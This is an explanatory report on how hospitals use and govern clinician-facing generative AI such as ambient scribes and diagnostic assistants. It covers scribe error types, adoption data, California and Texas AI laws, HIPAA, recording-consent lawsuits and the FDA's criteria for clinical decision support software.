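# Oversight of Generative AI Used by Clinicians in Hospitals

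## What clinician-facing generative AI is and how it works in a hospital

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound from an input. Most people know it as a chatbot they type into, but hospitals also use a lot of generative AI that patients never use directly. A doctor or nurse operates the software, and its output goes into the medical record or informs a treatment decision. The patient may learn of it only when someone asks for consent to record the visit.

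Nearly all of these products use a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Hospitals have used predictive AI for longer. It returns a number or a flag, such as a score for an inpatient's risk of sepsis. Generative AI returns sentences, which someone has to read to check whether they are right.

### Three kinds of tool

An *ambient scribe* records a clinical conversation and drafts a note for the clinician to review. The NHS calls it ambient voice technology. Scribes grew out of dictation and transcription software. Abridge, ThinkAndor and Microsoft's DAX Copilot made up more than 80% of ambient installations in June 2025 among US hospitals that use Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). *AI Scribes in Health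 Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025) describes an older forecast of three stages. In the first, clinicians write notes with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, software works alongside them, turning conversations into summaries. In the third, software handles the documentation and refers only exceptions to a human. The paper places health care in the second stage, where a clinician still has to approve each note.

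A *diagnostic assistant* offers a clinician possible diagnoses, tests or treatments for a patient. The most prominent in the United States is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' medical questions. It had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, an October 2026 summary of a paper in *JAMA*. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of the queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. The study also found that clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. An assistant is most useful for these questions, but a doctor is presumably also least likely to notice a wrong answer to them.

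A *general-purpose chat tool* is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that was not designed for medicine but that staff might use with patient information. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, contrasts such tools, which any clinician can open, with systems that the organisation selects and manages. A hospital may have no contract for the chatbot its staff use and no record of what they typed into it.

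*Clinical decision support* is an older, broader term for any software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care, including diagnostic assistants and simple drug-interaction alerts. Only some of this software is legally a medical device.

### One consultation, from recording to record

OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, was an early adopter of the AI scribe that Epic builds into its record system. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, two of the hospital's cardiologists, Meijer and de Jong (2026), describe how a visit works. The doctor opens the patient's chart on the desktop, asks whether the patient minds the computer listening in, and taps a phone that serves only as a microphone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the audio, and 15 to 60 seconds later a draft note appears in the chart. The doctor reads, corrects and signs it. *Accelerating ambient AI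 scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes much the same sequence, so OLVG's process is a fair example of how these scribes work.

An AI scribe that works from an audio recording misses anything that isn't said aloud. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) gives the examples of body language and visible distress, which a human scribe in the room might have written down. An AI scribe can also repeat an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on staged consultations in which the interpreter made 20 mistakes, such as leaving out a patient's remark about not hearing well. More than half of the mistakes passed into the notes of both products.

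**Speech recognition.** Software next turns the audio into a transcript. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that the same sounds can fit more than one string of words, especially when people talk fast, interrupt each other or use specialist terms. The software picks a statistically likely string, so its mistakes are usually real words. At OLVG, the stomach drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient reports no fun. Any cardiologist would spot those errors, but errors that read naturally are more dangerous. Topaz and colleagues cite a case in which older dictation software turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", and the patient underwent an unnecessary procedure. They also report that speech recognition is less accurate for Black patients than for White patients.

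The software also has to identify who said what. If it gets this wrong, the meaning can be false even when every word in the transcript is correct. For example, the transcript might attribute a clinician's question, "Any chest pain?", to the patient. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) describes the reverse error, in which a symptom the patient reported is attributed to the clinician and so becomes a finding. Doctors who read the note later will give a finding more weight than a symptom the patient reported.

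**The language model.** The model that writes the note works mainly from the transcript, including its mistakes. Some products also give the model the patient's chart. At OLVG, if the doctor says only "diuretic", the model can look up the prescription and write "furosemide 20 mg once daily". Access to the chart removes some errors, but the model can introduce new ones when it selects, condenses or rephrases information.

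- A *hallucination* is content in an AI output that nothing in the source supports. A note that records a physical examination the doctor never carried out is an example.
- An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out. The patient mentions dizziness on standing up, and the note covers only the knee pain.
- A *misattribution* assigns a statement or a fact to the wrong person. Clinicians who spoke to the researchers behind *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that gave a spouse's transplant status to the patient.

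For a scribe that reads the chart, the source is the conversation plus the chart, so a furosemide dose that appears in the chart is not a hallucination even if nobody spoke it aloud. Researchers also define hallucination differently. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, counts any incorrect or misleading text presented as fact, a much broader category than invented text. Some errors fit none of the usual labels. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a consultation in which the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back. Two commercial scribes documented it as care the patient had received, although the recording included the retraction.

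**The clinician's edits.** The clinician is the first person to check the draft, comparing it with memory, usually while the next patient waits. The interviewed clinicians reported fixing misspelled chemotherapy drugs and wrong pronouns. In one kind of error, a nurse came in to discuss another patient's chemotherapy order and the scribe wrote it into the note. Someone who was in the room can catch that fairly easily if they read the line. But Meijer and de Jong found the drafted histories long and dense. They also acknowledge that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, a habit they judged unsafe with AI drafts. Unlike a tired junior doctor's note, which may look hurried, an AI draft looks equally finished whether it is right or wrong. For this reason, *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of how scribes cope with noise, warns of silent failures that get past ordinary clinical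 checks. Omissions are even harder to catch because nothing on the page marks them.

**Signature and record.** When a clinician signs the draft, they take responsibility for it and it becomes part of the permanent record. Colleagues will rely on it, and increasingly so will other software. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a national survey in which 45% of hospitals used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart, 34% to write discharge summaries and 33% to summarise charts for nursing handoffs. A mistake the clinician misses before signing can therefore become input to another model. Mistakes also get harder to check with time. OLVG's system deletes the audio a week after it produces the note, which protects the patient's privacy but means nobody can later replay the conversation to settle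 what was said.

### Why the boundary between the kinds is thin

The three kinds of tool differ much more in how people use them than in how they work. A language model follows instructions from its developer or user, so the same model can turn a transcript into a clinical note when asked for a summary, or act as a diagnostic assistant when asked for the most likely causes of the symptoms. *Beyond WER* describes scribe pipelines as producing both structured notes and decision support.

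Vendors are already extending AI scribes beyond documentation. Epic's scribe can suggest orders as well as draft the note. Abridge, known for ambient notes, launched a platform in June 2026 that *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout* (Pennic, 2026) describes as an expansion into real-time claims and nursing workflows. Where a product is regularly updated software, an update can add a new function long after the hospital committee approved the scribe.

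A scribe can also stray into clinical judgement without any added function. One of OLVG's cardiology drafts contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. In the outpatient trial, a doctor complained that the scribe "jumped to conclusions that were not my own", and the researchers noted that it tended towards particular diagnoses and their typical features. The form of the note is probably part of the cause. A clinical note normally states what the doctor thinks is wrong and what should happen next, but doctors do not always say this aloud in front of the patient, so a model with a heading to fill may supply something plausible.

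So a product's name is a weak guide to what it does. Anyone who governs one of these tools needs to examine its output, and to do so again after each update.

### How many hospitals and physicians use these tools

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's information technology survey. Richwine and colleagues' analysis includes 2,203 hospitals that answered it between April and October 2025. In that period, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% in 2024. Another 25% had said in 2024 that they planned to adopt it within a year, so adoption grew well beyond what hospitals had planned. Ambient documentation was the most common use of any kind of AI, at 73%. Clinical decision support was at 54%, but that category includes both predictive and generative tools, so it does not show what share of hospitals had a diagnostic assistant as defined here. Among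 hospitals with generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from third-party developers and 61% got at least some from the company that supplies their record system, so many have more than one supplier to keep track of.

Other counts are somewhat lower. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* reports that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic had adopted these tools by June 2025, based on Epic's list of third-party product installations. In a 2026 poll of executives at 120 health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights, 68% reported AI note-taking, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). The three sources count different things, so their figures should not be read as a trend. In all three, well over half of the hospitals or systems covered have a scribe. None of them shows how many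 clinicians in each hospital use it, and a hospital with a pilot in one clinic may count the same as one with a scribe on every ward.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of doctors had at least one AI application in their practice in early 2026, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. In the same survey, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 28% for visit notes, charts and billing codes, and 17% for help with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians were using AI daily by November 2026. The title of Doximity's own announcement said that few of them have clear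 rules for it.

Adoption was lower in Britain in the most recent survey. *Ambient AI in primary care* found that in August 2025, 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners surveyed used an ambient scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. The survey did not cover hospital doctors.

### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses an ambient scribe that drafts 10,000 notes a week. If one note in a hundred had a serious fault, the scribe would produce 100 seriously faulty notes every week. They would be scattered across so many clinicians that each might see one only occasionally and attribute it to chance.

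The product has an optional feature called "insights", which suggests possible diagnoses from the same conversation. A setting in one vendor's product therefore determines whether the hospital's scribe is also a diagnostic assistant. What the hospital's managers must do about that setting depends partly on whether the hospital is in the United States, Britain or the European Union.

The hospital buys the software from the vendor, and clinicians use it. Patients supply the words that go into the notes and bear the consequences if a note is wrong, but they do not choose or operate the software, and they do not normally see a draft before a clinician signs it. If the patient is not the user, which rules, bodies and evidence govern what the tool does?

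## Which consumer and patient protection laws reach a tool that patients do not use

Patients do not buy or operate a hospital's scribe, so laws written for users of AI mostly do not apply to it. Something else has to trigger the law, such as a message to the patient, a vendor's sales claim, a recording, or a suggestion that informs care. The table applies the main US laws to the invented hospital's scribe, first as software that only drafts notes and then with "insights" switched on. It places the hospital in California and then in Texas because both states have unusually specific rules.

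| Law | What triggers it | Scribe that only drafts notes | With "insights" on |
|---|---|---|---|
| California chatbot laws | A consumer converses with the software | No | No |
| California AB 3030 | Generative AI produces a message to a patient about their health | Only if no licensed provider has read and reviewed the message | Same |
| California AB 1979 and SB 503, from January 2027 | AI output aids a decision about care | Probably not, depending on what the note contains | Yes; SB 503 only if there is a foreseeable risk of bias |
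| Texas SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes | Probably not | Yes |
| Texas HB 149 | A provider uses AI in relation to care | Probably | Probably |
| Texas and federal bans on deceptive practices | A vendor makes a misleading claim | Yes | Yes |
| HIPAA, the federal health privacy law | A vendor handles identifiable patient information | Yes | Yes |
| Recording-consent laws | Someone records a confidential conversation | Yes | Yes |

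### Laws on AI that talks to patients

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, is typical of the rules on consumer AI. *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists duties such as reminding users that the chatbot is not human and suggesting a break. Users can sue companies that break the law. These duties only make sense when someone is chatting with the software, so they don't fit a tool that a doctor uses while talking to a patient.

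A second California law, AB 1979, extends the state's medical confidentiality act to companies that offer consumers a "health care chatbot". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), limits that term to products marketed as supporting health services to a consumer. A diagnostic assistant sold to doctors therefore falls outside the definition, even if it runs on the same model as a consumer product and answers the same questions.

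AB 3030, in force since January 2025, comes closer to hospital work. It applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a written or spoken message to a patient about the patient's health. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* requires the notice at the top of a letter or email, on screen throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments or bills do not need the notice.

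A message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" is also exempt. Legislators added this exemption while the bill was under debate, according to an analysis by the Medical Board of California (2024). The official digest in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) still listed it as existing law in September 2026.

Under the exemption, AB 3030 does not apply to most clinician-facing tools. A scribe's note is mainly a record for staff, so it may not count as a patient communication at all. A take-home summary drafted by the scribe does count, but the hospital can send it without a notice once a clinician has read and reviewed it. The invented hospital would have to give patients a notice only if it sent summaries without that review.

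AB 3030 does not define "read and reviewed". It sets no minimum time for the review and requires no record of it, and the exemption applies whether or not the reviewer caught the mistakes. A clinician who signs without reading does not meet the condition, but the patient has no obvious way to know. Metnick, a health care lawyer, urged hospitals to keep review from becoming a rubber stamp and noted concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. The exemption is sensible if clinicians' review reliably catches errors, but the law does not settle whether it does.

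### California's new rules on decision support

SB 503 and the rest of AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, do reach tools used by clinicians. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Both define a "clinical decision support system" as AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or analysis that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. The "insights" feature fits that definition.

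AB 1979 requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent professional judgment when such a system informs their care. Hospitals also may not use AI alone to perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals.

AB 1979 probably does not cover a plain scribe, because it exempts documentation that "does not involve the application of professional judgment". But while the history in a note mostly repeats what the patient said, the assessment and plan state what the doctor thinks. It would be hard to argue that the OLVG draft advising a patient to continue chemotherapy was documentation without judgment. A hospital that relies on the exemption should check what its scribe writes in the assessment and plan.

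An earlier version of the bill would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that amendments removed this requirement by July. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. Epic opposed it, and the California Hospital Association and Kaiser Permanente opposed it unless amended. Opponents called it too rigid and said it failed to distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one. The enacted version protects a clinician's ability to disagree with the software but does not require anyone to check that the software's output is correct.

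Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, a bill that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding decision support software. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected because the bill would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. California clinicians still have the right to overrule the software, but not the bill's added protection against retaliation.

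SB 503 deals with bias, meaning worse access, care or outcomes for someone because of a protected characteristic such as race. Developers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support with a known or foreseeable risk of bias. For those systems, the developer must provide the hospital with documents on the training data, how it evaluated the product, and how to monitor it. The hospital must then monitor the system regularly and take proportionate steps to reduce the risk. Topaz and colleagues reported that speech recognition is less accurate for Black patients, so a feature that suggests diagnoses from a transcript has at least one foreseeable risk of bias. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome the documents, since developers are generally unwilling to provide them.

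Enforcement looks weak. AB 1979 gives the state medical boards jurisdiction over violations by physicians but sets no specific penalty for a hospital, and SB 503 specifies neither an enforcer nor a penalty.

### Telling patients in Texas

Texas passed two laws in 2025 on telling patients about AI. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommending a diagnosis or treatment from the patient's record. Practitioners who do so must review the records the AI creates, following Texas Medical Board standards, and tell their patients that they use AI. If the invented hospital were in Texas, switching on "insights" would trigger this duty to tell patients.

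HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, has been in force since January 2026 and is broader. A provider who uses an AI system "in relation to" a health care service or treatment must disclose this by the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This language probably covers a scribe. But the provider must disclose that the person is *interacting* with AI, which poorly describes a patient whose doctor is using a scribe to record the visit. Telling patients about the scribe is still safer. Only the attorney general can enforce HB 149, and must first give the provider 60 days to fix the problem.

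Neither Texas law waives the notice requirement when a clinician has reviewed the output, so a hospital could have to notify patients in Texas about a use of AI that requires no notice under AB 3030 in California.

### Accuracy claims made to hospitals

Laws against deceptive marketing can reach a clinician-facing tool because they apply to what the vendor tells the buyer. The best-known case involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises, charts and drafts notes on inpatients. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than 1 per 100,000.

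Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, alleged that such figures were false, misleading or deceptive under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and announced a settlement in September 2024. The Act allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but Pieces paid nothing. Instead it agreed to:

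- explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor support the claim
- stop misrepresenting its products' accuracy, testing and monitoring
- tell customers about the data and models behind its products, their known limitations, and misuses that could make errors more likely or cause harm

A claimed rate means little without this information. Suppose the invented hospital's vendor advertised the same figure. If the figure were per note, 10,000 notes a week would produce fewer than one severe hallucination every ten weeks. If it were per sentence, and notes averaged 30 sentences, there could be up to three a week. Either way, the figure would leave out omissions and depend heavily on what the vendor considers severe.

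The settlement neither decided whether Pieces' figure was true nor set an accuracy standard for Pieces or anyone else. It is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", so no court ruled on the evidence. Paxton's office said the claims were "likely inaccurate", while Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), Pieces also said that the agreement does not mention safety and that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations by risk. The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces says the attorney general can rescind it on request after one.

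Paxton also said that hospitals "must consider whether AI products are appropriate and train their employees accordingly", according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton’s press release over agreement*. This was advice in a press statement, and the agreement itself binds only Pieces.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue the same kind of claim nationally. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, including those aimed at business buyers. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable member of its intended audience about something that matters to their decision. A false error rate in a sales presentation to hospital executives could meet that test, although experienced buyers may be harder to mislead than the general public. The FTC generally cannot use Section 5 against genuine non-profits, which excludes many hospitals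 but not the companies that sell to them. A misled hospital cannot sue under the FTC Act and would need a claim under its contract or state law.

### Health privacy and the vendor contract

HIPAA (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act) covers the hospital and, through it, the vendor. A vendor that handles identifiable patient information on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" and must sign a contract that limits how it uses the information and requires it to protect the information and report breaches. HIPAA lets hospitals share information for treatment, payment and their own operations without the patient's permission. It therefore usually allows a hospital with such a contract to send exam-room audio to a scribe vendor without asking the patient.

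The vendor's contract should state how long the vendor keeps the audio, whether its employees may listen, and whether it may use recordings, with or without patients' names, to improve its products. A general-purpose chat tool is riskier because there is often no such contract. A doctor who pastes an identifiable note into a personal chatbot account has probably made an unlawful disclosure, even if the chatbot's answer is excellent.

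Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. This helps explain why those who object to AI scribes have turned to older laws on wiretapping.

### Consent to recording

California requires every party to agree before anyone records a confidential conversation. In late November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system that used Abridge's scribe. Saucedo says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from a July appointment. The lawsuit also alleges that the software inserted false statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented" (KPBS, 2025). Holland & Knight (2026) lists a second California case, Stewart v. Kurien, with similar allegations.

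If that allegation is true, the scribe was producing false evidence that the hospital had complied with the law. A hospital can reduce this risk by having staff record consent themselves, separately from anything the scribe drafts. It should also check whether the product's templates add a consent sentence by default.

The Sharp complaint cites damages of $5,000 per violation under the state penal code, ArcaMax reports. If the hypothetical hospital failed to get consent for one visit in a hundred, it would make 100 unlawful recordings a week. Damages would come to $500,000 a week if a court counted every recording as a violation.

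Patients filed another proposed class action in April 2026, this time in federal court, against Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Alston & Bird point out that the plaintiffs place the violation "at the moment of interception". On that theory, deleting the audio promptly or never misusing it would be no defence. Abridge, whose software made the recordings, is not a defendant. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) lists California's privacy and medical confidentiality acts and the Federal Wiretap Act among the laws involved. The federal act normally requires only one party's consent, which the doctor can give, unless the recording is made to commit a crime or another legal wrong. State law is therefore the main constraint on recording in most exam rooms.

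The lawsuits have since spread beyond California. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reports a case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a class action alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products, according to Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. Consent to a recording that helps the doctor write a note may not extend to product development, so what the hospital tells patients has to match its contract with the vendor.

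### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal action has threatened some of these state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for legislation to override many of them.

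An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress has to override the law or a court has to block it. Despite the order, Governor Newsom signed more than twenty new AI laws in California in autumn 2026. On October 8, the law firm Reed Smith still gave January 1, 2027 as the start date for the two decision-support laws. The invented hospital should prepare for that date, and its lawyers should watch for a federal statute or an injunction that changes it.

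A federal override of state AI laws would most directly threaten AB 3030, AB 1979, SB 503 and the two Texas disclosure rules. Wiretapping and deceptive-practices laws are probably safer because they apply to any technology. HIPAA is a federal law and already leaves stricter state privacy laws in place.

### Whether the note is right

A hospital could comply with all of these laws and still add 100 seriously faulty notes to its records every week. Every patient might know about the scribe and agree to the recording, and the vendor might have described its error rate honestly.

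Of these laws, HIPAA comes closest to addressing the accuracy of a particular note, because it gives patients the right to ask the hospital to correct it. The hospital can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Saucedo is asking for damages and for his records to be amended, as Becker's reported in *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The right to request a correction helps only patients who read their notes and recognise the mistake, and a patient is much more likely to spot a false statement about consent than a wrong examination finding.

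Proving the mistake may also be difficult. In 2026 a Washington judge ruled that patients have no right to the scribe's audio, treating it like a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. This was one of the first such rulings in the country, and courts elsewhere may disagree. Even where patients have a right to the audio, a hospital that deletes it after a week, as OLVG does, will often have nothing to hand over.

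None of these laws limits a scribe's error rate or requires anyone to test the scribe before a hospital uses it. Medical device law can require evidence that a product is safe and works, but only if the product legally counts as a device.

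## Deciding whether a tool is a medical device in the United States

In US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, therefore starts with *intended use*, the American term for a product's intended purpose. Evidence of intended use includes the vendor's statements, the product's design and how the vendor distributes it, according to FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisory committee on digital health.

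The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several categories of software from the definition of a medical device. Hospital AI may fall under the excluded categories for administrative software, record-keeping software or clinical decision support. The law applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. For example, switching on "insights" in the invented hospital's scribe could add a device function without making the note-drafting a device.

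The vendor usually decides whether its tool is a medical device, and no regulator checks that decision before the sale. A vendor that is unsure can ask the FDA for a determination. The hospital should ask the vendor for its written reasoning on each function, including the exclusion the vendor relies on.

### Administrative and record-keeping software

The administrative exclusion covers software that supports the running of a health care facility. *Step 2* of an FDA online guide for developers quotes the statute's examples, which include billing information, appointment schedules and business analytics. A clinical note does not obviously belong with these, but the FDA's 2024 briefing gave "facilitating clinical documentation" as an example of an administrative function. This helps scribe vendors, although the briefing was a discussion document and set no policy.

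The records exclusion covers software that transfers, stores, displays or converts the format of electronic records equivalent to a paper chart. It has three conditions:

- Health professionals, or people they supervise, created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records.
- The records are part of certified health information technology. In 2017 the FDA proposed not to enforce this condition if the software met the other two, according to Finnegan (2017).
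- The software does not interpret or analyse the records in order to diagnose or treat a condition.

A filing system for notes fits this exclusion easily. A scribe fits less well, because it composes the note and determines what to leave out. It also sometimes adds advice nobody gave, so a vendor's argument that it converts speech into the format of a chart would be an odd description of what it does.

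Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring an excluded records or clinical decision support function back under device law after public notice and comment, as *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices?* explains. The Secretary must first find that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This power does not cover the excluded administrative functions.

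### The four criteria for clinical decision support

Software that analyses a patient's information can still fall outside device law if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The table paraphrases the criteria, with examples from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance on how it interprets the statute. The guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else.

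| Criterion | In plain words | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Reading a radiologist's written report | Analysing the scan |
| 2 | It works from medical information, such as facts about the patient, guidelines and published studies | Using one blood glucose result | Using continuous glucose monitor readings |
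| 3 | It offers a health professional options and leaves the judgment to them | A ranked list of treatments | One specific diagnosis or directive |
| 4 | The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software | Ranked cancer drugs with the full study reports | Ranked depression treatments without the full study reports |

Criteria 1 and 2 both concern the software's inputs, which are classified partly by how often measurements are taken. Routine vital signs from a clinic visit are medical information, while hourly oxygen and heart rate readings are a pattern, even if the software gets them from the patient's record. A diagnostic feature that works from clinic notes could therefore become a device function if the vendor lets it read monitoring data from the wards.

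Audio raises a similar problem. The guidance treats software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device. At a March town hall, an FDA official said that software making mental health recommendations from voice characteristics would likely fail criteria 1 and 2 (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). An ordinary scribe uses only the words, but if its vendor added a feature that inferred depression from a patient's tone of voice, that feature would probably be a device.

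Only software for health professionals can meet Criterion 3. Software that gives patients or their carers the same recommendations meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules against it.

Criterion 4 demands the most from a vendor. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the information the software needs and how good that information must be
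- in plain language, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, on what data and with what results
- the facts about this patient that bear on the recommendation, including any that are missing

Vendors may use other methods if clinicians can still review the basis for a recommendation themselves. A large training set alone does not meet this condition. In one of the guidance's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The software is a device because the doctor cannot see exactly which information it used, how closely the training cases resemble the doctor's own patients, or which variables most affected the result.

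### What the 2026 guidance changed

The FDA issued the guidance on January 6, 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. The four statutory criteria stayed the same, but the agency changed how it interprets them and when it will enforce the rules.

**Single recommendations.** Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment still fails criterion 3. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now exercises *enforcement discretion*, a stated policy of not enforcing requirements that could legally apply. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another is software that lists conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (a differential diagnosis) but gives a single diagnosis when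 the alternatives are highly improbable.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that many readers wrongly take the FDA's policy to cover all software that gives a single recommendation. The policy does not cover software that gives one recommendation when others would also be appropriate. Software that it does cover is still legally a device, and the FDA could end the policy without any action by Congress.

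The example closest to a scribe is software that uses a radiologist's findings to draft a summary for the report and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist then reviews, revises and finalises the text. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this software, but it would oversee a version that analysed the image itself, or one that drew its diagnosis from information nobody could trace to "well-understood and accepted sources".

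**Time-critical uses.** The FDA used to consider urgency under criterion 3 and now considers it only under criterion 4, reasoning that a clinician who must act immediately has no time to check the basis for the software's recommendations. National Law Review pointed out that some wording in the January 6 text still tied urgency to criterion 3 and suggested this was an oversight. The FDA removed wording of this kind from the reissued version.

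Urgency still matters, because software that fails criterion 4 cannot benefit from the new enforcement policy. The FDA will not enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events, but it will oversee software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours. Alarms for sepsis or stroke remain devices. However, an official said at the town hall that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet criterion 4.

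**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The FDA says it can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to miss something because the software did not flag it, and that urgency makes it worse. The guidance uses it to explain why criterion 4 matters, but does not require vendors to measure how often clinicians accept wrong suggestions. Some developers may need to run usability tests, but when someone at the town hall asked which would be suitable, the official had no specific recommendations.

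### Whether a clinician can review the basis of a language model's recommendation

Criterion 4 is the hardest to apply to generative AI. At the town hall, the FDA official said that a language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. The official was restating the criterion, not explaining how a language model could meet it, and the guidance has no worked example involving a language model.

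A vendor can argue that the doctor needs to review the reasons for a recommendation but not to understand the neural network. Suppose "insights" suggests an inflamed artery in a patient's head, citing the patient's age, a new headache and pain on chewing, and linking to a current guideline. The doctor can confirm those facts with the patient and read the guideline. Doctors accept advice from colleagues on the same terms, without knowing how the colleague's brain produced it. The guidance also lists AI among the approaches a vendor may use, if the vendor explains it at a suitable level.

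One objection is that a language model also generates the reasons it displays, so they may be a plausible justification that played little part in producing the answer. The doctor can check whether the stated reasons support the diagnosis, but not whether something irrelevant influenced the answer or something important had no effect on it.

Training data are another difficulty because, as the FDA's 2024 briefing acknowledged, developers typically cannot know everything in the very large datasets behind these models. A vendor that does not know what is in the data will struggle to tell a doctor whether they represent the doctor's patients. It will also struggle to show that a recommendation came from accepted medical sources, so the model may also have trouble meeting criterion 2. *A future role for health applications of large language models* lists variable output, poor explainability and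 hallucinations among the obstacles to approving such products as devices. Variable output and poor explainability also make it harder for a product to qualify as a non-device.

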